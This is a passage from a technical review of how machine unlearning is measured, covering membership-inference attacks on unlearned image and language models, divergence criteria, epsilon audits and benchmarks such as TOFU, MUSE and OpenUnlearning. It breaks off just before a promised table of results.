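An auditor should base any statement about an attacker's chances on the upper end of the interval for the true divergence. In the earlier example with 40 forgotten images, the interval ran from zero to 0.27 nats. The auditor could state that an attacker who sees one score from this attack, at even odds, is right at most 68% of the time. Up to 7.5% of forgotten examples could still have scores that are 100 times as likely under forgetting. If a larger audit lowered the upper end to 0.02 nats, these figures would fall to 55% and 0.55%.

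Both statements are about a randomly chosen forgotten example and an attacker who uses only its score. A statement about a person with many records would require scores grouped by person, from enough people to estimate how one person's scores vary together. A statement about a particular photograph would require many unlearned and retrained models, as in the per-example attack of Hayes and colleagues.

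An auditor needs a large held-out sample to report a true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, 10,000 held-out examples would include only ten false positives, and at 0.001% it would take a million examples to get as many. No sample can establish a limit on the ratio for everyone, because it may miss a rare range of scores entirely. Establishing that limit would require a proof about the unlearning procedure.

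## What can still leak when the divergence is zero?

A membership attack reduces what it observes from a network to one score per example, and the criterion compares only the distributions of those scores. If forgotten and unseen examples have the same output distribution, every attack on those outputs gives them the same score distribution. But two groups can also have the same score distribution when their output distributions differ. A network can also hold information in its weights that its outputs don't show.

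### What a score leaves out

Let $z$ stand for everything the attack reads about an example, and $s=G(z)$ for the attack score. With $P$ for forgotten examples and $Q$ for unseen ones, the divergence between the readings splits into two parts:

$$D(P_z\,\|\,Q_z)=D(P_s\,\|\,Q_s)+\mathbb E_{s\sim P}\big[D(P_{z\mid s}\,\|\,Q_{z\mid s})\big]$$

The term $D(P_s\,\|\,Q_s)$ is the score divergence. The other term on the right measures how much forgotten and unseen examples *with the same score* still differ, and the criterion doesn't limit it.

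Suppose an attack can check two things about each example: whether the network is confident and whether the gradient is large. Each is true for half of the unseen examples and half of the forgotten ones. The two are independent for unseen examples but always agree for forgotten examples. An attack that scores examples by confidence alone gives high scores to half of each group, so the score divergence is zero. But the joint distribution of both readings for forgotten examples has a divergence of $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats from the one for unseen examples. If the two groups are equally common, an attack that guesses "forgotten" whenever the readings agree is right 75% of the time.

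The extra term disappears if the attack outputs $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the reading under $P$ and $Q$. All examples with the same score then have the same ratio $p/q$, so their readings give no further evidence about whether they were forgotten or unseen. A good enough attack can therefore detect any difference between forgotten and unseen examples that appears in the readings. But nobody knows $p$ and $q$ for a real network, so evaluators must try several attacks instead.

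### Unlearning against one attack and testing with another

Sula and colleagues tried this with ReMI. They used a white-box attack to guide the unlearning and tested the result with a black-box attack, then did the reverse. Before unlearning, the black-box attack recognised 100% of the forget set and the white-box attack 92.5%. Afterwards they recognised these shares:

| Share of training data forgotten | Black-box attack, after unlearning against the white-box one | White-box attack, after unlearning against the black-box one |
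|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 25% | 42.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 92.5% |

The white-box attack receives the gradients as well as everything the black-box attack receives. If it had used all this information perfectly, unlearning against it would have defeated the black-box attack too. Presumably it relied heavily on the gradients, so unlearning against it left traces in the class probabilities.

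Unlearning against the black-box attack gave little protection from the white-box attack, which became more successful in one case. Sula and colleagues also found that black-box guidance worked less well against the black-box attack itself, especially for the simple CNN and ResNet-18 on STL10, so the weak protection may not be entirely a failure to transfer. Some of these networks may never have come close to meeting the unlearning criterion for the attack used to guide them.

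The table has other weaknesses. Sula and colleagues don't identify the dataset or the architecture, and every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which is consistent with a test on only 40 examples. With that few examples, a rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Sampling error that large can't explain the contrast between the two columns, but it could explain most of the differences within the black-box column. The attack's false-positive rate is also missing, as it is in ReMI's main results, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining 40% is leakage.

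Using a better attack in the criterion could catch this kind of leak. An evaluator could run both attacks and compare the distributions of *pairs* of scores, whose divergence is at least as large as that of either score alone. This requires a larger sample, because 20 bins for each attack make 400 possible pairs of bins, far too many for a forget set of 40.

### When errors on different examples cancel out

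Pooling scores, as mentioned earlier, can hide differences between individual examples. Suppose half of the forgotten images and half of the unseen ones are easy to classify, and the rest are hard. On the unlearned model they get these scores:

| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Unseen | 0.6 | 0.4 |

This could happen naturally. A network is often confident about easy images it has never seen, so they look a bit like members. Unlearning might push the scores of easy forgotten images too low while leaving traces of the hard ones, which the network had to memorise. Among both the forgotten and the unseen images, half the scores are 0.4 and half are 0.6, so the score divergence is zero. But an attacker who knows which images are easy can identify every forgotten image.

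The per-example attack of Hayes and colleagues, an adaptation of LiRA that they call U-LiRA, avoids this by judging each image separately. It reads the probability of the correct label and converts it to log-odds, $o$. From many models it estimates the mean and standard deviation of $o$ in two situations, $\mu_1,\sigma_1$ after a model has unlearned the image and $\mu_0,\sigma_0$ if the model never trained on it. It then fits a normal curve $\mathcal N$ to each and calculates a membership probability:

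$$\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

Ideal unlearning would make this one half for every forgotten image.

The experiment took a lot of computing. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, so about half the networks had trained on any given image. They made each network forget 40 random sets of 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models in total. They used half of these to fit the curves, with 128 models per image for each situation, and the other half as targets.

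For comparison, they used a single attack on all images. This attack had an advantage because they trained it on labelled outputs from the network it was attacking, whereas U-LiRA had to learn from other networks. Without any unlearning, the two attacks did about equally well. After the two best unlearning methods, U-LiRA's lead over random guessing was two to three times as large as the single attack's. For example, if the single attack were right 55% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 60% to 65% of the time. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the single attack, which takes less compute, may still be good enough for choosing between methods.

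The gap was also large for language models. When Hayes and colleagues tried to make PaLM 2 forget planted false answers or made-up personal details, such as a named person's salary, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed around 80% or higher throughout unlearning.

Testing one unlearned network reveals little about how well the procedure protects a particular image. Hayes and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same image and then had each unlearn it, varying only the order of the training batches. The average membership probability was above 0.9, but in ten of the networks U-LiRA misclassified the image as unseen. A person whose data was in one of those ten would look safe, although the same procedure usually exposes them.

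In principle, the criterion could use U-LiRA as its attack. If the fitted curves were exact, and every image were equally likely to be forgotten or unseen, U-LiRA's output would be the ideal score $p/(p+q)$ for the image and its log-odds taken together. A score divergence of zero would then rule out a difference in log-odds for any image, so the cancellation in the table couldn't happen. The obstacle is the compute needed to train all those models.

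### How far to trust U-LiRA

The fitted normal curves are not exact. Hayes and colleagues built an artificial case in which the log-odds for forgotten examples form two humps, with almost the same mean and variance as the single hump for unseen examples. U-LiRA was right only about 58% of the time, while an attack that did not assume normal curves was right almost 80% of the time. On one real CIFAR-10 image, U-LiRA was right 50.1% of the time and the other attack 55.6%. An unlearning method could therefore do well against U-LiRA just by producing distributions that normal curves fit poorly.

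Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) raise three other objections in *Data-Unlearn-Bench*. One is that a network can get a perfect result by giving the same output for every input. Whether it can depends on which models represent the unseen case. The CIFAR-10 experiments used models that had unlearned *other* images, so an unlearning method that always produced constant networks would be undetectable. But Hayes and colleagues' published algorithm uses retrained models, and their language-model experiments used models that had never been through unlearning. A constant network would stand out against either. Hayes and colleagues also treat accuracy as a separate requirement and discarded runs that failed the unlearning method's own standards.

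Another objection is that U-LiRA draws a new random forget set each time, so it averages over the other examples forgotten with a given one. Suppose a person deletes 50 photographs of themselves. If only one were in the forget set, the network would still learn that person's face from the other 49, and the result for the deleted one could be quite different than if all 50 were forgotten together. Rinberg and colleagues prefer to fix the forget set and compare each example's outputs on 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models, using the per-example KL divergence from *Attribute-to-Delete*.

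They also object that U-LiRA doesn't fully match the formal definition of unlearning, which requires the whole distribution of the model's outputs to be close to a retrained model's. This is a fair objection to any attack that uses a single number. U-LiRA ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* describes RULI, a more recent per-example attack by Naderloui and colleagues that measures both how well the unlearning worked and the privacy risk for each example.

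### Probabilities of neighbouring classes

The wrong labels a network assigns matter most when it has to forget a whole class. A network retrained without cars usually classifies them as trucks. Many unlearning methods stop a network from answering "car" but don't reproduce this error.

*On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* tests for this difference by training a classifier to separate test images of trucks from those of the other remaining classes, using only the network's confidence in "truck". It then applies the classifier to test images of cars. The table shows the share of cars that the classifier did not label as trucks, which should be as low as it is after retraining.

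| Method | Cars that did not look like trucks |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.1% |
| Further training on the retain set | 22% |
| Raising the loss on the forgotten class | 76% |
| Random labels for the forgotten class | 81% |
| Further training that favours sparse weights | 97% |

An observer who sees a network treat cars in this unnatural way can infer that someone removed the class. If each class is one person's face, as in some face-recognition systems, this reveals who asked to be deleted. The observer still can't tell whether a particular photograph was in the training data, because the test uses only images that no network trained on.

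For the same reason, the criterion might miss this leak even with a perfect attack. The network may treat held-out cars in the same unnatural way as forgotten ones, so comparing the two might not reveal the leak. Comparing forgotten cars with held-out images of all classes doesn't solve the problem, because even a retrained network fails that test. The evaluator has to compare the network's treatment of cars with a retrained network's.

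The paper's remedy is to take the original model's probabilities for a photograph of a car, remove "car", rescale the rest and train the network towards the result. A photograph with probabilities of 0.90 for "car", 0.08 for "truck" and 0.02 for everything else would get 0.80 for "truck" and 0.20 for everything else. When this training changed only two layers, the share of cars that didn't look like trucks fell to 3.1%, compared with 51% when all the layers could change. The two-layer version does well on the test but leaves most of the network's weights unchanged.

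### Relearning as a sign of what the weights hold

Deleting a class from a network's last layer hides the network's information about it, but the earlier layers still compute the features that let the network recognise it.

Golatkar and colleagues tested for leftover information by retraining unlearned networks on the forgotten data and counting the epochs until the loss fell to a fixed level. A network that has kept useful information should need fewer epochs than one that never saw the data.

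Some methods that looked successful by their error rates failed this test. Raising the loss on one CIFAR-10 class to forget it gave an error of 100% on the forgotten images and 20.2% on the test set, much like retraining. Yet networks unlearned this way, and those trained on random labels, quickly recovered perfect performance on the forgotten data. Networks unlearned with the noise-based methods of Golatkar and colleagues took longer, closer to the time for a network that had never seen the data.

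A network can learn some data quickly just because the data is easy or resembles the retain set, so relearning time has to be compared with the time a retrained network takes to learn the same data. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because the added noise raised the networks' error on the retain set from zero to between 2% and 3%, and a network damaged in this way might learn anything more slowly.

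No black-box attack used in the criterion can detect information that doesn't affect the outputs, but a white-box attack sometimes can. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on one example, the loss falls by about $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient, so an attack that reads gradients already measures how fast relearning would start. An attack could also train copies of the network on each example and record how fast the loss falls. If forgotten examples were relearned faster than unseen ones were learned, the score divergence would be positive. If the forgotten class were cars, however, this comparison could still miss leftover features for recognising cars, because they would speed up learning on held-out cars too.

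### Comparing the model before and after deletion

So far, we have assumed that the attacker has only the unlearned model. But a company that offers a model as a service has usually offered the earlier version too, and anyone could have saved its answers.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that comparing the models from before and after unlearning can expose a deleted record, even when the company retrains from scratch. The attack uses the class probabilities that both models give to the same record to decide whether it was in the original training data and later removed. On a decision tree that generalised well, an ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, while the attack that used both models had an AUC of 0.89. Deletion had therefore exposed records that the ordinary attack could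 barely detect. The attack on both models was also more confident of the right answer than the ordinary attack in 85% of cases.

Comparing an example's scores on the two models works well because it cancels out the example's own difficulty. Suppose unseen examples average 0.30 on both models, while forgotten examples average 0.32 on the original model and 0.30 on the retrained one. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the change in an example's score between models has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and is independent of its original score.

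| What the attacker sees | Divergence (nats) | Best success at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original model | 0.02 | 54% |
| Score on the retrained model | 0 | 50% |
| Change between the two | 2 | 84% |

A difference of 0.02 is small next to the variation between examples, but it is twice the standard deviation of the changes. (The figures assume normal distributions.)

Even the best attack could not detect this leak under the criterion, because the criterion compares scores for forgotten and unseen examples only on the unlearned model, which is perfect in the example. Extending the criterion to pairs of scores from both models would reveal the leak, but exact retraining would then fail the test. The leak comes from letting people query both models, so making unlearning match retraining more closely can't remove it.

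Chen and colleagues found that the attack also worked when the company deleted several records together or added new records at the same time. Showing only the highest class probability didn't stop the attack, but returning only the predicted label did, as did training with differential privacy or smoothing the probabilities.

### What deletion reveals about everyone else

The criterion compares the forget set with held-out data, so it doesn't measure the privacy risk to people whose data stay in the training set. Their data are supposed to influence the model, so a successful attack on them doesn't show that unlearning failed. But deleting one person's data can make it easier to identify other people's data as part of the training set.

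Researchers first noticed this outside unlearning and called it the *privacy onion effect*. In the test that *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* describes, experimenters use LiRA to find the training examples that are easiest to identify, remove them, retrain the network, and check the examples that had been hardest to identify. Some of these are now vulnerable, like the new outer layer of a peeled onion. A plausible reason is that the network memorises an unusual photograph less when the training set contains even stranger ones.

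Approximate unlearning can also make retained examples leak more, because many methods continue training on the retain set and may overfit it further. Hayes and colleagues ran their per-example attack on retained images before and after unlearning. With one method, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, the attack did better after unlearning on nearly 70% of the retained images.

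It is less clear whether retraining also exposes the retained data as a whole. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, an attack identified 80.3% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as members before retraining and 92.9% after it. (Another table gives 90.9% for what appears to be the same experiment.) But the paper doesn't report how many unseen images the attack labelled as members. If that number also rose, the attack may just have become more likely to label any image a member.

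*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing on equal numbers of retained and unseen images and counting errors on both. In its main experiment, an attacker asks the company to delete 5% of the training data, and the company retrains from scratch. The attacker then tries to find out whether *other* images are in the training set.

| Network and dataset | Original model only | Retrained model only | Both models |
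|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| All-CNN, SVHN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

An attacker who sees only the retrained model gains less than two percentage points, which could be chance in a test on 1,000 images. Seeing both models adds 8 to 13 points. Xue and colleagues explain that a network has memorised the retained images and stays confident about them after retraining, while its confidence in unseen images shifts more.

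The result for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 may exaggerate the effect. The model's accuracy on unseen images fell from 81.3% to 67.1% after retraining, a surprisingly large drop for losing 5% of the data, and this would have made its confidence on those images shift unusually far. On SVHN, however, accuracy fell by less than one point and the attack still gained about 12 points from the second model. Few individuals own 5% of a company's training data, though the attack also worked well when 2.5% was removed.

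Xue and colleagues also state a theorem that a second model reveals extra information exactly when retained and unseen examples change differently. This can't be true in general, because if the original model already revealed every example's membership, a second model would add nothing, however differently the two groups changed.

The same comparison can sort examples into retained, unseen and forgotten. Both models tend to assign a high probability to the correct label of a retained example and a lower one for an unseen example. For a forgotten example, the probability tends to fall after unlearning. When the unlearning method was retraining, the attack in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* sorted 92.5% of examples correctly on Tiny-ImageNet and 59.3% on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time on either dataset.

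The criterion never scores the retained data, so a better attack on the forget set can't detect harm to them. An evaluator could replace the forget set with the retain set in the formula and check whether the retain set's divergence from held-out data is larger on the unlearned model than on the original. This would reveal greater exposure through the unlearned model, but not what an attacker learns from comparing the two models.

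Defences against the comparison either reduce the networks' accuracy or only partly work. Differential privacy reduced the attack of Xue and colleagues to between 51% and 53%, but it also lowered accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points. Returning only labels doesn't affect accuracy, and Chen and colleagues found that it stopped their attack. But it only reduced the three-way attack's share of correct answers from 62.9% to 53.3% on a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

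## Which other tests say more about forgetting?

An unlearned model can match a retrained model's scores on one attack and still leak information that the attack doesn't detect. The usual formal definition of approximate unlearning avoids this problem by limiting how well any test can tell the two models apart. Few methods for neural networks have been proven to satisfy this definition, and no experiment can confirm that a method does, so most evaluators rely on estimates or on substitutes that are easier to compute.

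### A limit on every test

Let $W_u$ be the weights of an unlearned model and $W_r$ those of a retrained one. Both vary from run to run. By the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues use, a method achieves *$(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning* if every set $B$ of possible weights satisfies

$$P(W_r\in B)\le e^\varepsilon P(W_u\in B)+\delta\quad\text{and}\quad P(W_u\in B)\le e^\varepsilon P(W_r\in B)+\delta$$

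This applies differential privacy's limit on probability ratios in both directions, to whole models instead of attack scores. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution.

A test may do anything with the weights, such as running a membership attack or training the network further, as long as it ends by answering "unlearned" or "retrained". The weights that lead to the answer "unlearned" form a set, so the inequalities hold for that set whatever the calculation was. Let FPR be the chance that the test calls a retrained model unlearned, and FNR the chance of the opposite mistake. Then

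$$\mathrm{FPR}+e^\varepsilon\,\mathrm{FNR}\ge1-\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{FNR}+e^\varepsilon\,\mathrm{FPR}\ge1-\delta$$

Adding the two shows that, if the two cases are equally likely, the test is wrong with probability at least $(1-\delta)/(1+e^\varepsilon)$. With $\delta=0$, it is right at most 52.5% of the time if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 73% if $\varepsilon$ is 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, the limit is 99.3%, so the guarantee allows an almost perfect test.

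This definition and the score divergence can disagree in both directions. A network with constant output has a score divergence of zero, but it is easy to tell from a retrained one, so it meets the definition at a finite $\varepsilon$ only if $\delta$ is close to 1. A retrained network satisfies the definition perfectly, but its score divergence can be positive if the held-out data are badly matched. However, the definition doesn't limit what an attacker can learn if they also have the original model.

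*TOFU* points out that such a condition is hard to verify after the fact. Nobody can check every set of weights for a network with millions of weights, so evaluators can only try particular attacks and see how large $\varepsilon$ must be to explain the attacks' success.

### Estimating $\varepsilon$ in the NeurIPS competition

Triantafillou and colleagues did this for the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2023. The 1,121 teams worked on a network that predicts people's ages from photographs of their faces, and wrote procedures to make it forget some of those people. The organisers evaluated each procedure one photograph at a time:

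1. They produced 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models with different random seeds.
2. They recorded the log-odds that each model gave to the photograph's correct label.
3. They tried many rules for telling the two groups of numbers apart. Some rules used a single threshold. Others used two thresholds and assigned everything between them to the more concentrated group, because some procedures gave log-odds that were bunched too tightly rather than too high or too low.
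4. They converted each rule's error rates into an estimate of $\varepsilon$ and kept the largest.

The conversion rearranges the inequalities above:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

For example, a rule with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20% gives an estimate of $\ln(0.8/0.05)\approx2.8$ when $\delta=0$. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so a finite estimate can't exceed $\ln512\approx6.2$.

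Like U-LiRA, this method compares each example only with itself, but it keeps the forget set fixed and doesn't assume normal distributions. A procedure's true $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the true value for its most exposed photograph, because the definition covers tests that look at a single photograph's log-odds.

The competition's final score leaves out some of this detail. A photograph's points halve with each increase of 0.5 in its $\varepsilon$, and the organisers averaged the points over the forget set before adjusting for lost accuracy. In a forget set of 1,000 photographs, one completely exposed person would lower the average by only about 0.1%.

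In their 2024 analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues found that several of the leading entries beat the existing methods they tested. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the network's weights, and its score fell more than any other entry's when adjusted for accuracy. Most entries first damaged the network's memory of the forget set, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise, and then repaired the network by training on the retain set. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the winners kept their lead after light tuning. The comparison favours the entries somewhat, because the teams had tuned them for this score.

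The analysis also tested the popular shortcut of comparing an unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set with a retrained model's. Several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores, so the accuracy gap is a poor substitute for the forgetting score.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The most careful version trains 1,024 fresh models of each kind in each of 20 repetitions, for a total of 20,480 original models and 20,480 retrained ones. Reusing the trained models across repetitions reduced the total to 2,048 and barely changed the ranking. The competition needed even less computation because it started every unlearning run from the same original model, but this version underrated one entry, which added little randomness of its own. Even this version requires 512 retrained models, so it only makes sense for choosing a method that a company will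 use many times. The company then has to trust that the method works equally well on new forget sets.

### An audit that can refute a claimed $\varepsilon$

The auditor that Sarmasarkar and colleagues published in July 2026 needs no retrained models. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sets aside part of the training data as candidates for forgetting and divides it into batches.
2. In each run, the auditor picks half of the batches at random, trains a model on them and the retain set, and then applies the unlearning method to those batches. The other half never enters training.
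3. Using the unlearned model, the auditor guesses which batches the model unlearned and which it never saw. The auditor must guess equally many of each, but may skip uncertain batches.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses, averages over the runs, and calculates the smallest $\varepsilon$ that could plausibly explain the result.

The auditor makes the guesses by fitting normal curves to each example's log-odds, using separate runs of training and unlearning. The auditor also knows the network's starting weights and the order of the training data.

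The last step works out how often the auditor could be right if the method were as good as claimed. Every choice of batches would then lead to a model within $\varepsilon$ of one trained on the retain set alone, so models from two different choices would be within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. With just two batches, one unlearned and one unseen, the auditor would be right with probability at most $e^{2\varepsilon}/(1+e^{2\varepsilon})$. If the auditor is right 90% of the time, then $e^{2\varepsilon}\ge9$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.1. The full calculation covers many batches and allows for lucky guesses, so the bound holds with 95% confidence.

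Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited methods on CIFAR-100 and on a network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For CIFAR-100 they chose the forget set either at random or from mostly different classes than the retain set. These are the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for three methods without a guarantee for such networks:

| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
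|---|---|---|---|
| One large correction based on the loss's curvature | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

Two *certified* methods, which come with a proof of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, had very small bounds on CIFAR-100. One of them repeatedly shrinks the weights and adds noise, and its bound stayed near zero in every setting. Neither was tested on Shakespeare.

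The numbers above 50 are less dramatic than they look, because a ratio such as $e^{80}$, which has 35 digits, describes thousands of images taken together. By the formula, an auditor who makes 3,000 guesses per run reaches a bound of 80 by being right about two-thirds of the time. On Shakespeare the auditor made only 100 guesses per run, so even perfect guessing would have given a bound of about 34. The 16.1 for further training corresponds to being right about 88% of the time. The lower numbers for Shakespeare therefore don't show that the methods forgot text better than images.

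The comparison between certified and other methods needs the same caution, because the two groups didn't face the same audit. For the certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used six batches of 750 images instead of 4,500 single images, because one image affects the model too little for the auditor to do better than chance. With six batches and 100 runs, even an auditor that always guessed correctly would get a bound of only about 3.2. The certified methods did well in their audit, since the auditor's guesses were far from perfect on the noisy one.

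A lower bound can refute a claim of unlearning. The curvature method is proven to unlearn for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the lower bound of 142.5 shows how badly the guarantee can fail for them. But the calculation assumes $\delta=0$, so it doesn't strictly refute a claim that allows a positive $\delta$.

A bound of zero doesn't prove forgetting, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The noisy certified method had a bound near zero even with a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. On two simple convex problems, where Sarmasarkar and colleagues expected a closer match, the auditor's bounds were about 1.1 and 11.1 for mechanisms with a certified $\varepsilon$ of 100. These gaps could come from weak attacks or from loose proofs, and the audit doesn't show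 which.

### LoTUS compares class predictions

All of this takes many training runs. *LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for cases where even one retraining is impractical, such as a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Like the original criterion of Sula and colleagues, this measure compares the unlearned model on the forget set with the original model on unseen data, but it uses class probabilities instead of attack scores.

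For each class $c$, let $P_c$ be the unlearned model's average prediction for forgotten examples of that class, and $Q_c$ the original model's average prediction for unseen ones. With $k$ classes, the *retrain-free Jensen-Shannon divergence* is

$$\frac1k\sum_{c=1}^k\mathrm{JS}(P_c,Q_c)$$

This test needs no attack model or bins. It compares class by class, so a difference in the mix of classes doesn't look like a leak. A useless network that gives every class the same probability would score badly, because the original model is usually fairly confident about unseen images.

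However, averages can hide differences between individual photographs. Suppose the original model gives every unseen cat photograph a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". If the unlearned model gives half of the forgotten cats a probability of 1.0 for "cat" and the other half 0.6, the average is again 0.8 and the divergence is zero, but an attacker could still identify every forgotten photograph. The measure also shares the weakness of scoring forgotten and unseen photographs on different models.

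Spartalis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the KL divergence of attack scores and a Jensen-Shannon divergence that compares unlearned and retrained models one example at a time. That supports using the KL divergence to rank methods, but it doesn't show that a value of zero means the model has forgotten, since two highly correlated measures can reach zero at different points. Their unlearning method also steers the network's accuracy on forgotten data towards the original model's accuracy on unseen data, so the measure and the method have nearly the same target.

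### What the SWAP test guarantees

The SWAP test of Tu and colleagues has a firmer basis because, in theory, any attack has an average advantage of zero against retraining. This result requires exchanging the forget set and the test set. Tu and colleagues prove that if the data is instead divided in two random ways, an attacker who recognises particular examples can have the maximum advantage of 1 even against retraining.

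They also connect the test to the formal definition. If a method satisfies the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ inequalities for every forget set, no attacker's advantage, averaged over all ways of dividing the data, can exceed

$$2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^\varepsilon+1}\right)$$

With $\delta=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit on the advantage is about 0.1. It reaches 1 at $\varepsilon=\ln3\approx1.1$, and beyond that it no longer restricts the advantage. A small measured advantage also doesn't establish a small $\varepsilon$.

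Tu and colleagues checked the connection on networks trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of every example. Without any unlearning, the score (one minus the advantage) was 0.972 at $\varepsilon=50$, 0.960 at 150 and 0.932 at 600, compared with 0.587 without differential privacy. The scores follow the expected trend, but any score is consistent with the theorem at such large values of $\varepsilon$, so the experiment doesn't really test it.

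Tu and colleagues' results for selective synaptic dampening, a method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set, show how much the choice of test matters. The method had the best SWAP score of the approximate methods, 0.888. But in an ordinary comparison of forgotten and test examples, the attack's AUC was 0.756 after this method and 0.620 with no unlearning, which would mean the method increased leakage. Tu and colleagues regard the ordinary AUC as the unreliable measure, partly because it didn't fall steadily as the privacy protection became stronger. But nobody knows the true leakage of these networks, so the experiment can't show which ranking is right.

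### TOFU's test for language models

With language models, evaluators can often produce one retrained model, because they only have to repeat the last stage of training. In *TOFU*, researchers fine-tune a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

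For each question, *TOFU* calculates a *truth ratio*:

$$R=\frac{\text{average of }P(\text{wrong answer})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased right answer})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

The exponents stop long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. A model that knows the facts has low ratios. The forget quality discussed earlier is the p-value for the difference between the two models' ratios.

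Using a retrained model as the reference matters a lot here because *TOFU*'s answers have a recognisable style, so a model trained on the other authors can predict them fairly well. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), such a model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forget set, compared with about 8 on questions from outside *TOFU* that it had never learned. A test that used those outside questions as its reference rejected all 16 candidate models in each of three runs. Even successful unlearning could not have passed that test, and the score divergence has the same problem when the held-out data is badly matched.

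The truth ratio can also miss retained knowledge. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, tried to make a model forget two authors by raising its loss on answers to questions about them. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value improved from $-20.73$ to $-5.03$, but the model still reproduced some of those answers word for word. Raising the loss on one wording apparently changed the probabilities of the paraphrases more than it changed the model's behaviour.

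This example shows why a rising p-value shouldn't be treated as progress. The test still clearly rejected the bad model, since a value of $-5.03$ means a p-value of about 0.00001. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead of paraphrases, they got $-31.05$. That figure can't be correct for 40 questions per model, because the smallest possible p-value is about $10^{-22.7}$, but the copied answers support the researchers' point without it.

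Their alternative, FADE, goes back to KL divergence. It samples 100 answers per question from each model and estimates

$$D(p_r\,\|\,p_u)+D(p_u\,\|\,p_r)$$

where $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the distributions of answers from the retrained and unlearned models. Nobody has to choose reference answers in advance, and the true value is zero only if the two models answer alike. By this measure, many unlearning methods moved the model *further* from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning. Two models retrained with different seeds also have a FADE above zero, so Cho and colleagues plot that level as the baseline.

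### PrivLeak, MUSE's membership test

The closest relative of the score divergence in language model research comes from Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark in which models must forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. They describe perfect unlearning as giving the forget set and held-out texts similar distributions of attack scores, but then reduce the comparison to an AUC. With $A_u$ as the AUC on the unlearned model and $A_r$ as the AUC on a retrained one,

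$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{A_u-A_r}{A_r}$$

The attack, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely words in a text. Subtracting $A_r$ corrects for a mismatch between the two sets of texts. In *MUSE*, a positive PrivLeak means overshoot and a negative one means that too much influence remains, so the AUC must be the chance that a forgotten text looks *less* familiar than a held-out one. If $A_r$ is 0.5 and $A_u$ is 0.9, PrivLeak is 0.8.

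Lee and colleagues found severe leakage with seven of the eight unlearning methods they tested. But a PrivLeak of zero is a weaker result than a score divergence of zero. If half of the forgotten texts score below every held-out text and the other half score above them all, the AUC is 0.5, but the score divergence is infinite and an attacker could perfectly separate the forgotten texts from the held-out ones.

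### How well these measures hold up

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested the tests. They trained 30 models on *TOFU*'s forget set in various forms and 30 without it, and checked how reliably each measure told the two groups apart. Then they took unlearned models that a measure had passed, and checked whether the result survived rounding the weights to four bits or briefly retraining on the forgotten data. Rounding can't add information about the forget set, so if an attack works better afterwards, the information was in the weights all along. In these results, 1 is the best possible value:

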